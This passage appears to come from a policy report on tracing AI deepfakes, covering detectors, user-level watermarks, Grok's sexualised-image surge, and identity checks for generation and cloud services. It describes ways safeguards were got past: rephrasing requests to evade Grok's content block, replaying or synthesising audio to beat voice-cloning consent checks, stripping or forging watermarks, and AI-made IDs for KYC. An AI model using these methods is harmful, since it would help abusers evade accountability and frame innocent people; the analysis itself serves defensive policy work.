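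State courts have ruled the same way. In *State v. Amyda*, a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her as she slept. Police never found the device that recorded it, and the defendant argued that AI could have made it. Brown (2026) reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The woman had recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the man's hand, and the defence had no evidence that anyone had tampered with this video.

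The survey counts only the challenges that judges know about. In response to it, one judge described a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to an indictment. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the government later dropped the case and that the fabrication came out when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the recordings, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed them.

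If the draft rule ever took effect, litigants would have a reason to try several detectors and submit only the result that helped them. Suppose a defendant's lawyer runs a genuine video through ten detectors, each of which wrongly flags 5% of genuine files. If their errors were unrelated, there would be a 40% chance that at least one flagged the video. A judge would need to ask how many detectors the lawyer had tried.

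The rules leave the final decision to people. A paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) questions this, arguing that the system relies on an unstated assumption that judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough, or at least know when they can't.

### The case for using detectors anyway

Detectors can check huge numbers of files quickly. Wang and colleagues' method takes milliseconds per image, and at five milliseconds each, one machine could check a million uploads in under an hour and a half. False alarms matter less if people review the flagged files before anyone acts on them. In the invented example, reviewers who spent a minute on each flagged file would need about 1,000 hours, compared with nearly 17,000 to review every file, and they would still see 95% of the synthetic files.

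Detectors also need no information about anyone's identity. A site can check every upload without asking users for ID or storing their prompts, and police can test a file without learning the names of innocent people. That is an advantage over a warrant to identify everyone who asked a chatbot for a certain kind of picture.

Content analysis can help clear the person in a fake long before anyone finds its maker, as it could have done at Pikesville. But a detector can also miss the fake. If a victim's employer runs the picture through a free tool and gets a score of only 2% likely to be fake, the victim is worse off than if nobody had tested it.

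Content analysis can also produce leads, as Pindrop's did after the Biden robocall. These leads only need to be right fairly often, because the identified company's records will confirm or refute them.

### Redmiles's objection about consent

Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, thinks the focus on detection misses what is wrong with sexual deepfakes, which is that someone has used a person's likeness for sexual content without their consent. In the Lawfare podcast episode *Consent in the Age of AI* (DiResta, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), she distinguished the question "Is this media fake?" from "Is this media of me?"

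A perfectly accurate detector can still fail to separate harmful images from harmless ones. Footage from a hidden camera in a woman's bathroom is genuine, so a detector would pass it. A picture that a woman makes of herself with AI for her own use is synthetic, so a detector would flag it. Redmiles and her colleagues interviewed 28 people from online communities that make sexual content with AI. Three said they had made such images of people without their consent, and several others had turned down requests to do so. A detector would flag the work of all 28, whether or not the people shown had consented.

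US law already largely follows her reasoning, since the Take It Down Act covers genuine images as well as fakes. A woman's testimony that she did not consent therefore matters much more than proof that a picture is synthetic.

The objection has less force outside sexual images. If the Pikesville recording had been genuine, the public would have had good reason to hear it, and it was wrong only because it was fake. The same is true of the robocall. Even a woman shown in a sexual deepfake may want proof that it is fake, to show an employer or relatives who believe it is real.

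Software that checked for consent would first have to recognise the person in the picture. Redmiles says there has been almost no research on how well face recognition works on generated images, whose pixels follow different patterns from those in photographs. Developers designed face recognition for settings such as borders, where the aim is to be sure of someone's identity, but a deepfake can do harm if acquaintances merely think they recognise the person shown, and even a cartoon might be enough for that. The software would also need a record of consent. If that record were attached to the file as metadata, every site would have to preserve and respect it.

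Platforms can avoid much of this by believing people who report an image of themselves. Redmiles considers this approach reasonable where a site accepts reports, although activists have filed false reports in bulk to get sex workers' own material removed. Believing reports does not help with sites that exist to host such images, and a woman cannot report a fake she does not know about.

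## Watermarks that carry a user's identifier

Detectors and model attribution cannot identify a customer. A user-level watermark is meant to do so by joining content analysis to account records:

1. When someone opens an account, the generation service assigns it a random string of bits (ones and zeros) and stores the string in a table.
2. Whenever the account makes a picture, the service's software hides the string in it.
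3. When a harmful picture turns up, the service runs a decoder that reads a string from it. Some of the bits may be wrong if someone has cropped or compressed the picture.
4. The service compares this string with every string in its table and finds the account that agrees in the most places.
5. If the match is close enough, the service opens that account's generation record.

In the invented case of the nurse, a user-level watermark would have let the service find the account from the picture alone, even if the son had used a VPN.

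Because the watermark stays in the file, the service would not need to keep a copy of the picture, only the table that matches identifiers to accounts. Police would still get the account details even if the service had already deleted the prompts.

These watermarks reduce privacy because every customer's pictures, including those of a satirist who publishes anonymously, carry an identifier. If a public decoder displayed the identifier, strangers could also see that two anonymous accounts were posting the same customer's work. A service can prevent this by keeping the decoder private or by using a different identifier for each picture.

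### Hiding a string in a generated picture

Many image generators are latent diffusion models. They start from random noise in a compressed form of the picture and remove the noise in steps, guided by the prompt. A final network then expands the result into a full-size picture.

In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues hid the string by altering that final network. They first trained two small networks together, one to hide 48-bit messages in ordinary photographs and the other to read them after random cropping and compression. They kept only the reading network, and adjusted the generator's final network until the reading network could detect one chosen message in every picture the generator produced, while keeping the pictures close to the unadjusted network's output. The adjustment took a minute on one graphics processor.

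Because the message is built into the network, someone with a copy cannot simply switch it off. The published code for Stable Diffusion instead adds its watermark after generating the image, and a user can disable it by changing one line.

To test whether they could identify users, the researchers made 1,000 versions of the final network, each with its own message, and generated 100 pictures with each. They then searched for the right user among 100,000, most of whom existed only as extra strings in the table. They identified the right user for 98% of unaltered pictures and 40% of pictures that had been cropped to half their size, brightened and compressed. They never matched a picture to the wrong user. Fernandez and colleagues point out that someone who made three such altered pictures would still have about an 80% chance of being identified from at least one. That assumes the three results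 are independent, which may be wrong if the person alters every picture in the same way.

This design would be hard to run in a consumer service because each user needs a separate version of the final network. Making a million versions at a minute each would take one processor almost two years, and the service would have to store them all and load the right one for every request. The method better suits a company that supplies its model to a few hundred business customers.

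*CLaW* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same unmodified generator for every user. A small network turns the account's 48-bit message into a faint pattern, which the software adds to the compressed picture during the last tenth of the noise-removal steps. By then the picture's content has largely settled, so the pattern disturbs it less, and fewer steps remain that could erase the pattern. The software also previews the picture as it forms and strengthens the pattern if the message is hard to read.

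Researchers tested CLaW on two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, with up to a million simulated users. Nearly all unaltered pictures led to the right user. The table below shows the average after eight kinds of alteration, applied one at a time, including heavy JPEG compression, cropping away a fifth of the picture, blurring, brightening and drawing lines over it. RivaGAN is an older method that adds the mark to a finished picture.

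| Registered users | CLaW, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | CLaW, FLUX.1 | RivaGAN, Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 98.6% | 99.4% | 92.3% |
| 100,000 | 97.9% | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 96.5% | 98.0% | 85.7% |

Accuracy falls as the table grows because a damaged message could resemble more strings, and the service therefore has to require a closer match.

Pictures that circulate online have often been altered in several ways. When Song and colleagues combined cropping with compression, CLaW's score for telling marked pictures from unmarked ones fell from nearly 1 to about 0.8, where 1 means no misses or false alarms. In another test, the decoder read 99% of the bits correctly from 100 screenshots, but only 84%, or about 40 of the 48, from 100 phone photographs of a screen. That is probably too few to safely identify one user among a million.

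### When the picture starts as somebody's photograph

When a user asks the service to edit an uploaded photograph, the AI editor redraws much of the picture, which can destroy even a watermark that survives compression.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACEMARK*, first tested existing watermarks on 90 kinds of edit, such as making hair blond, with 100 registered users. The watermark RoSteALS identified the right user 97.5% of the time after edits by InstructPix2Pix, but only 25% of the time after edits by SDXL-Turbo. Another watermark, VINE-R, identified the right user 53% of the time after InstructPix2Pix and 92% after SDXL-Turbo. Because the two editors changed the pictures by almost exactly the same amount, whether a watermark survives seems to depend on the combination of watermark and editor. A service can choose a watermark that suits its own editor, but it does not know which editor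 someone will use on the picture next.

TRACEMARK trains its watermark to survive editing by including the editor in training. One network adds a user's pattern to the uploaded photograph, the editor makes the requested change, and a second network predicts which user's pattern is in the result. Training uses each wrong prediction to adjust both networks but does not change the editor.

In a test with 100 users, TRACEMARK identified the right user 90% of the time after face edits made with the editor used in training. Accuracy was 88% with one editor not used in training (79% at a different setting), but only 43% with another. In a separate test with 500 users and four kinds of face edit, accuracy averaged 87.5%.

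These figures probably overstate the method's performance, because the test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures. TRACEMARK also did not clearly outperform existing watermarks. RoSteALS was better on the editor used in training, and two others, including VINE-R, averaged over 98% on the unfamiliar editors when Wu and colleagues ran them at the larger picture size they were designed for.

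It would also be awkward to run as a service. Each model handles one kind of edit and took about four and a half hours to train on six processors. A model trained on edits that make people smile identified only 12% of users when the instruction was to imitate Van Gogh. When new users join, the service has to retrain its models.

The greatest danger for investigators is that TRACEMARK always picks the registered user whose pattern is closest, even if the photograph contains no watermark. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a real service would need a rule for rejecting weak matches.

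### How often chance names an innocent account

With a string of bits, a service can calculate how strict that rule has to be. Suppose that the decoder runs on a picture with no watermark and returns what amounts to a series of coin flips. The chance that those flips match one particular account, with up to *e* wrong bits allowed in a message of *k* bits, is the number of strings that close to the account's own, divided by the number of possible strings. Multiplying by the number of accounts, *N*, gives an upper bound on the chance that the picture matches any account at all:

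chance of a false match ≤ *N* × [C(*k*,0) + C(*k*,1) + … + C(*k*,*e*)] / 2^*k*

Here C(*k*,*i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *k* bits are wrong.

A 48-bit message has about 281 trillion possible strings. If a service has 1,000 accounts and wants at most a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, it can allow four wrong bits, so at least 44 of the 48 must match. The number of strings within four bits of a given account's string is 1 + 48 + 1,128 + 17,296 + 194,580 = 213,053. Dividing by 281 trillion and multiplying by 1,000 accounts gives a false-match chance of about 0.76 in a million. Allowing a fifth wrong bit would raise it to 6.8 in a million.

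With a million accounts, the service can allow only one wrong bit. Each account then matches 49 possible strings, and the chance of a false match is about 0.17 in a million. Allowing two wrong bits would raise that chance to 4.2 in a million.

| Accounts | Bits that must match, out of 48 | Chance of a false match, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 0.31 in a million |
| 1,000 | 44 | 0.76 in a million |
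| 100,000 | 46 | 0.42 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 47 | 0.17 in a million |

Above about 281 million accounts, even a perfect match would not meet the limit, and the service would need a longer message.

Song and colleagues measured false matches by testing 6,000 pictures without watermarks against a million registered users. When they required 44 matching bits, 0.05% of the pictures matched an account, an average of three per run. With 45 bits, 0.01% did. The formula gives upper bounds of about 0.076% and 0.007%, so the measurements fit it reasonably well for so few pictures. Both measured rates are far above one in a million, and confirming a rate that low would require testing many millions of pictures.

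Stricter thresholds also miss more of the real culprits. CLaW traced 98.5% of marked pictures with a threshold of 44 bits and 97.3% with 45, and it would trace fewer at the 47 bits that the one-in-a-million limit requires. In the main test it traced 99.8% of unaltered pictures from the same generator among a million users. That test probably used a looser threshold, since the rate is higher than the one at 44 bits, so the accuracy figures in the earlier table can't be assumed to hold at a one-in-a-million error rate.

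The calculation assumes that the bits read from an unmarked picture behave roughly like coin flips. Fernandez and colleagues found that, at first, the bits their watermark reader extracted from ordinary photographs were heavily biased and correlated with each other, so they had to add a correction before they could rely on the formula. A defence lawyer facing a watermark match should ask whether the company has checked its own reader's output on ordinary photographs.

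The limit also applies to each file tested, so a social network that tested a billion uploads could expect up to 1,000 false matches, each linking a picture to a customer who had nothing to do with it.

A watermarked picture can also lead to the wrong account if damage changes one customer's string so that it is closer to another's. Among a million random 48-bit strings, about 380 pairs would differ in four places or fewer. For a pair that differs in exactly four, two wrong bits could leave the damaged string equally close to both. A service can largely prevent this by choosing strings that differ in many places, as Wu and colleagues did when they tested the older watermarks. It should also refuse to name anyone when two accounts are nearly tied.

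### Removing a mark and forging one

A person who wants to hide can damage the watermark by heavily altering the picture or having another AI model redraw it. Wu and colleagues cite earlier attacks showing that keeping the decoder secret does not prevent this. A model run at home may not add a watermark at all. In either case investigators lose a lead, but no innocent person comes under suspicion.

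Forgery is more dangerous because it can put a real person's identifier on a picture that person never made. If a service hides the same string in much the same way in all of an account's pictures, someone who studies enough of the ones posted online may be able to work out the hidden pattern and add it to another picture. This risk probably applies to CLaW, which adds the same basic pattern to all of an account's pictures and varies only its strength.

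Suppose a man wants to frame a colleague who posts AI cartoons of her cat. He copies the watermark from the cartoons onto a fake nude of their manager and posts the image online. The service's decoder reads the colleague's identifier, perhaps with all 48 bits correct. The formula doesn't protect her, because it covers only chance matches.

The service's own records could clear a user whom a watermark wrongly identifies as the maker of a fake. If the service keeps its outputs, or even a short fingerprint of each one, it can check whether the user's account made the fake. A service that deletes everything to protect its users' privacy also deletes this evidence. Police who find a watermark match should therefore ask for the generation record, and should not treat the match as proof if the record is gone.

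Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSeal*, try to make forgery itself much harder by tying each watermark to the content of its picture:

1. An image-captioning model writes a short description of the picture.
2. The service signs the description with a private key, a secret number that only it holds.
3. The software puts the description and the signature into a QR code, the kind that phones scan.
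4. A neural network hides the QR code in the picture so that people cannot easily see it.
5. To check a picture, someone extracts the code and tests the signature with a matching public key, which the service can give to anyone. They can also compare the signed description with what the picture shows.

Without the private key, a forger cannot sign a description of a new picture. The forger could still try to move an old code to another picture, but the description would fit only if the two pictures looked alike. Zhou and colleagues tried to move codes between similar pictures by blending the code in faintly and by training their own copy of the hiding network. Both methods produced unreadable codes.

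The same network hides the code and, run in reverse, extracts it, so publishing it would give forgers a tool for inserting codes. Zhou and colleagues assume that companies will keep the network on their own servers, which means that the public can check a signature only with the company's help. The description is also a weak safeguard for deepfakes, where the important detail is whose face appears, because a caption such as "a woman sitting on a sofa" fits many women. A more detailed description needs a denser QR code, which is easier to damage.

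Even the basic version is fragile. It tolerates slight blurring and light JPEG compression, down to a quality setting of about 84, whereas CLaW's mark usually survived a setting of 50. Brightening a picture by more than a tenth, or editing more than a tenth of its pixels, can make the code unreadable.

Zhou and colleagues consider this acceptable because, they argue, losing a watermark does little harm to the companies and artists whose work carries it, while a forged one can ruin a reputation. That priority is reasonable for a company worried about being blamed for pictures it did not make, but the loss would matter much more to a woman trying to find out who made a fake of her. A service could meet both needs with a sturdy watermark to find a likely account and a signed one, where it survives, to confirm the match. MetaSeal identifies the model's owner or the artist, but a service could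 presumably add an encrypted account number to the signed message.

### What the companies have deployed

The watermarks that the large companies offer the public identify the company, not the customer. Most of these companies use SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind.

| | Google | OpenAI | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check a file | Anyone, through Gemini, Search or Chrome | Anyone, on a web page or through a programming interface | Anyone signed in to the site |
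| Files | Images, video, audio | Images, audio, PDFs | Audio |
| What the answer reveals | Whether Google's AI made or altered it | Whether an OpenAI tool processed it | Whether ElevenLabs made it |

Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a tool for recognising AI content and does not mention accounts. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Its images also carry signed provenance metadata, which can record which tool made them and when. The time could help police narrow down which of the company's logs to search.

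OpenAI comes closest to ruling out user-level marks. It says on its help page that its signals "do not include details about the user, organization, or prompt", and that a positive result does not identify who created the content. A random number that only OpenAI could match to an account might not count as a detail about the user, but nothing public suggests that OpenAI uses one.

ElevenLabs makes the strongest claims about tracing. Fletcher, in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, writes that the company's systems "are already designed to trace content back to the user who generated it". He adds that each audio file gets its own pattern, and that nobody can copy the watermark onto audio that ElevenLabs did not generate. If the company recorded which pattern went into which file, the watermark would identify the user, but Fletcher does not say that it keeps such a record.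 He describes the tracing as older than the watermark, which fits the robocall case, so the company probably traces users by searching its logs.

No public source confirms that any of the three companies puts an account-level mark in its files. They may have decided they do not need one. A company that keeps its outputs can usually search them for a match, and a user-level mark would expose its customers to forgery.

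A positive result from one of the public tools is still a much better lead than a detector's guess, but the tools leave large gaps:

- **Old files.** No ElevenLabs audio made before June 2026 carries the watermark, according to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*. For an unmarked clip, the company's tool falls back on its older classifier. The classifier catches 80% of the company's audio if nobody has modified the file, according to ElevenLabs' *Audio detector*.
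- **Resold models.** OpenAI warns that coverage varies for its models on Microsoft's Azure, the service whose customers' keys Storm-2139 used.
- **Separate tools.** ElevenLabs notes that its detector cannot read the SynthID marks of Google, NVIDIA or OpenAI. An investigator who does not know where a clip came from has to try each company's tool in turn.
- **Edited originals.** A mark from OpenAI shows that one of its tools processed the picture, but not how much the tool changed. Someone could put a genuine photograph through the tool with a trivial edit and then point to the mark as evidence that the photograph is fake.

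If a check finds no signals, OpenAI draws no conclusion, because the file may have lost them or come from a model that never added them.

The tools are useful to victims as well as the police. A woman can check a sexual fake of herself without involving anyone else, and OpenAI says it does not store the files people submit unless the law requires it. If the result is positive, she knows which company to name in a police report and can ask it to preserve its records. Police would still need legal process to learn whose account it was, unless the company itself reported the user. ElevenLabs promises on its *Safety* page to refer criminal activity to law enforcement.

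## Identity checks before generation

A user-level watermark or a prompt log leads investigators to an account, but that account may be registered with only a throwaway email address. A know-your-customer (KYC) check is supposed to link the account to a real person before anyone generates an image. Some generation services ask for a payment card and so rely on the issuing bank to have verified the cardholder's identity. A few ask for a passport and a live selfie.

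An identity check can help police find someone who has made a harmful deepfake, and it can also put people off making one. Events after X restricted part of Grok's image tool to paying subscribers in January 2026 offer some evidence on both effects.

### Grok's paid-only rule

X has a public Grok account that alters photographs at users' request and posts the results as replies. In late December 2025 users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis. Requests surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them sexualised women.

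Grok's image tool had been free, with daily limits, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 9 January, Grok began telling users without a paid subscription that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. The message, which 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* quotes, invited them to subscribe "to unlock these features". X's safety team later said the limit would help hold people who abused the tool accountable.

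On 14 January X announced a content block as well. Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Both measures left large gaps:

| Where the user asked | From 9 January | From 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| In a public post to Grok's account on X | Subscribers only | Subscribers only, with the content block |
| Through X's own image-editing menu | Free | Journalists could still undress women with free accounts |
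| In the separate Grok app or website | Free | Still free, and more explicit than on X |

X's paid-only rule for Grok pictures applied to requests in public posts, where tracing was already easiest because each request appeared next to the result under the user's X account name. Requests in the app and on the website were private, so a victim could not see who had made them, and X did not ask those users for a card. TechSpot suggested that X mainly wanted to keep the controversial pictures out of its public feed.

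The British prime minister's office called the rule "insulting" to victims because it made creating unlawful images a premium service. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, called it "the monetisation of abuse". Refuge accepted that payment might slightly reduce the number of images and make users easier to trace, but said traceability was little comfort when so few people are convicted of intimate image abuse.

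### Payment or the content block?

The rule significantly reduced the number of images that Grok posted, according to Conger and colleagues. What happened to the share of sexual images is more revealing, because a payment rule and a content block should affect it differently. Suppose that users ask for 100,000 pictures a day and half of the requests are sexual. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Sexual images | Other images | Sexual share |
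|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50% |
| Payment rule that turns away nine in ten users | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Content block that stops nine in ten sexual requests | 5,000 | 50,000 | 9% |
| Both | 500 | 5,000 | 9% |

The payment rule and the content block prevent the same number of sexual images, but only the block changes their share of all images generated. The payment rule would also change that share if subscribers asked for a different mix of pictures than other users.

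*AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the research group AI Forensics, found that the share of Grok's posted images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half in late December to below 10% by 13–14 January. That looks more like the effect of filtering than of a payment requirement, and AI Forensics also took it as a sign that X had installed safeguards. X announced the block only on 14 January, so it had probably begun filtering earlier. Some of the fall could also have come from people losing interest in the trend or moving to the free app, which the sample did not cover.

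The content block also had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis afterwards but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. TechSpot, citing The Verge, reported that people in the UK could still undress women in photographs with free accounts, often by rephrasing the request. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported on 1 February that non-subscribers could still edit images.

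Even so, the block also restricted people who were willing to give their names, which an identity check cannot do. The British government, which had condemned the paid-only rule, claimed "vindication" after the block. Ofcom (2026), the UK's media regulator, welcomed the new measures but continued its investigation of X.

### Did payment identify anyone?

No public case appears to show police identifying a Grok user through a subscription payment. In the Bucks County case, detectives used email and IP addresses, and in the Tuck case, the FBI already knew its suspect.

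Some evidence suggests that having a card on file did not deter people. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, said that many of the accounts making sexual images of her were already verified, a status that X sells for $8 a month. She also objected, in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026), that victims would have to report the images and police would have to spend resources tracking people down. The deepfakes expert Henry Ajder told Nolan that users can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods.

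Ajder is right about careful users, but many offenders are careless, and a card payment gives investigators another chance to catch a mistake. The payment record helps only if investigators request it, so a payment rule probably does little beyond reducing casual use unless police have time to follow up.

### Checking identity documents

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a stricter identity check for organisations that build its models into their own software, and applied it to the image model it released to developers that month. Someone at the organisation has to show a government-issued ID, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes it harder for one person to open many accounts. People who made pictures in ChatGPT did not have to pass the check.

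OpenAI's check identifies only the developer. If 10,000 people make pictures through one verified company's app, OpenAI has the name of somebody at that company, and police must ask the company who made a particular picture. The check also doesn't stop someone from using a stolen API key. Storm-2139 stole keys from real businesses that could have passed any identity check, and the keys would have worked just as well for the thieves afterwards.

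Anthropic began checking some individual users of its Claude chatbot in April 2026. Claude is mainly a tool for text and code, so its check matters here as a model for image and voice services. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, it works like this:

1. A user tries to use certain capabilities, or Anthropic selects the account during a routine integrity or safety check.
2. The user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic refuses scans, screenshots, photocopies and digital IDs.
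3. The user may also have to take a live selfie.
4. Persona Identities, an outside company, processes the images and keeps them. Anthropic can look at the records through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy the images to its own.

Persona must delete the data under limits that Anthropic sets. Anthropic says it discloses verification data outside the two companies only when valid legal process requires it. The prompts and the passport image are in different places, although Anthropic controls both. Under the Stored Communications Act, police can get a customer's name and address with a subpoena, but they would probably need a court order or a warrant for the passport image, because it is not on the law's list of basic details.

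In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the market research firm Forrester expects the check to deter hackers and make it easier to track users' activity accurately, but also expects frustrated users to leave. Forrester considers strong checks unnecessary for simple queries, such as a summary of a sports team's strategy. The same argument could apply to image generation, since a service has much less reason to identify someone who wants a drawing of a dragon than someone who uploads a photograph of a neighbour.

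### What voice-cloning companies ask

A voice-cloning company needs to know who its customer is and whether the person whose voice the customer wants to clone has agreed. In March 2025 the consumer organisation Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a test in which its staff tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing recordings. It concluded that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

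| Company | What identified the customer | What showed consent |
|---|---|---|
| Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT | Name and email address | A ticked box or similar statement |
| ElevenLabs | A $5 payment | A ticked box or similar statement |
| Descript | Name and email address | A recording of a consent statement |
| Resemble AI | A $1 payment | Audio recorded live |

The testers got past Resemble AI's live recording requirement by playing their colleague's voice from a computer, although IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that the resulting clone was not convincing. Descript's check was the best of the six, according to NBC Miami, but a customer could get past it by using another company's tool to generate the consent statement in the victim's voice.

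A company can check consent well and identity poorly, or the reverse. Descript had the strongest consent check, but a user who got past it had to give only a name and email address, both of which could be false. ElevenLabs relied on the customer's own statement that they had consent, but it took a payment that could be traced.

Consumer Reports recommended that companies collect credit card details so that they can trace fraudulent audio to whoever made it, according to JikGuard's *Most AI voice cloning tools aren't safe from scammers, Consumer Reports finds* (2025). It also advised them to make the speaker read a unique script, watermark the audio, block the cloning of influential people's voices and refuse to generate phrases typical of scams. A unique script would stop someone from playing an old recording, but another tool could still read the script in a cloned voice. Consumer Reports'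 most drastic suggestion was that companies supervise cloning instead of letting customers do it themselves.

ElevenLabs had considered such measures much earlier, after users of the message board 4chan made a fake Emma Watson read from *Mein Kampf*. The company said it was thinking of requiring payment details or "full ID identification", according to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse*. It required a payment card for cloning by the time of the New Hampshire robocall, but even a passport check would have led only to Paul Carpenter, not to Steve Kramer, who had hired him. ElevenLabs now says it vets customers at sign-up and requires verification for its professional cloning tool.

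Nobody outside these companies knows how well their checks work. In April 2026 US senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED how many users they had flagged for breaking their rules against scams and fraud. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) reports that she also asked what share they had caught before the user generated a voice without consent, and what share afterwards. Those figures would show whether the checks mainly prevent abuse or detect it after it has happened.

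### Checking who rents the computers

Someone who does not want to use a generation service can rent a powerful computer from a cloud company and run an open-weight model on it. The cloud company has no log of prompts, but it could check the customer's identity before renting out the computer.

In 2023 Microsoft proposed three duties, which it summed up as knowing the cloud, the customer and the content. Developers of powerful models would know which cloud services were running them, companies would know who was using the models for sensitive purposes, and the public would be able to tell when AI had made a piece of content. The first two duties would help police find an account holder, while the third would mostly help them recognise a fake.

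The US government had already started work on checks for cloud customers. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to propose rules for verifying foreign customers of American cloud companies. He was concerned that hackers could rent a machine for an attack, abandon it and quickly rent another. President Biden's 2023 order on AI extended the plan to foreign companies that resell American cloud services, and added reports on foreigners who train large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published that January, combined both orders into one proposed rule.

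Under the text in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), a cloud company would take these steps:

1. Find out whether a new customer is American, and stop there if so.
2. Ask a foreign customer for a name, address, email address, phone number and source of payment.
3. Verify the customer's identity, with documents or by other methods, before opening the account.
4. Decide what to do if it cannot verify the customer, such as refusing the account, restricting it or closing it.
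5. Keep the records, including the IP addresses and times of access that it collects to check who controls the account, for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

The proposed two-year retention period is far longer than the 30 days for which some generation services keep prompts, and the proposal lists helping law enforcement among its purposes. It could have mattered in the Storm-2139 case, where all four named suspects were abroad. If one of them had openly rented the group's Amazon computer, Amazon would have had a verified name under the proposal.

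Its use against deepfakes would still be limited. It covers rented computing power, not finished image tools, so a foreign customer of a nudify site would go unchecked. It also exempts Americans and doesn't apply to people who generate images on their own laptops. Some commenters on an earlier notice doubted that it would stop hackers, who know how to avoid identity checks. Others warned about the cost, or said the threat of restrictions on foreign accounts would drive business to cloud companies abroad.

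The proposal had not become law as of March 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports and the reseller rules. The basic identity check, however, rests on Trump's own 2021 order. China already requires generation services to verify their users' real identities. The United States has no general identity check requirement for companies that make synthetic media, though the FCC has proposed checks on phone customers.

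### What everyone else gives up

An ID check applies to every customer, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 make harmful deepfakes. Checking everyone would mean collecting 10,000 identity documents for each offender. If the service checked only the 500,000 users who upload photographs of a person, and all the offenders were among them, it would collect 500 for each. That is still a lot, but it is a twentieth as many, and everyone else could stay anonymous.

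Some people have good reasons to make synthetic media anonymously, such as a satirist in a small town or a woman who uses an invented voice to describe how her husband abused her. A service can keep them anonymous to the public while knowing who they are, but their protection then depends on how well the company resists demands for its records. ID checks would make reverse warrants in particular more dangerous, because a list of everyone who asked for a certain kind of picture would contain verified legal names instead of a mixture of real and invented ones.

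The First Amendment does not stop a private company from asking for a passport, but a federal law requiring ID for all image tools would probably face a First Amendment challenge. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets under the same amendment.

**Leaked documents.** Someone whose ID is stolen cannot easily change their face or date of birth, as they could a password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers who broke into a contractor's system might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Many of those users had sent in the photographs to prove their age.

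Anthropic's arrangement reduces part of this risk, because a thief who broke into its own systems would find no ID images. But Discord's leak also came through an outside company, and a company that verifies customers for many services is an attractive target. Deleting the images soon after the check and keeping only the name and the result would be a better protection. Police would lose the photograph, which helps in spotting an impostor, but they would still have a name to investigate.

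Forrester expects some of Claude's users to switch to companies that do not ask for ID, or to run models themselves. If a deepfake maker does this, investigators lose the whole generation record the old service would have kept, so a strict check could make the most determined offenders harder to trace.

Grok's surge suggests that many offenders are not so determined. Nudify sites and downloadable models were available throughout 2025, yet the number of images Grok posted rose about fourteenfold when undressing people on X became a craze. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour from Grok, compared with an average of 79 on the five other leading sites, according to Nolan. Many of Grok's users had probably never looked for a specialist site, and not all of them would if X turned them away. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, makes a similar point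 about voice cloning. She told Claburn that open-source software complicates matters but that it is still worth pressing American companies to do better.

**AI-made documents.** Software can also produce the identity document that a check asks for. Yurii Nazarenko, a Ukrainian, ran OnlyFake, a website that generated images of false documents, including driving licences for all 50 US states and passports for about 56 other countries. Customers could make the document look scanned or photographed on a table, and could buy up to 1,000 at a time with cryptocurrency. According to *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the site produced more than 10,000 images, which customers could use to get past the know-your-customer (KYC) checks of banks and cryptocurrency exchanges.

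Nazarenko pleaded guilty in February 2026 and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. The maximum sentence was 15 years, but in June the judge decided that the year he had already spent in jail was enough, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

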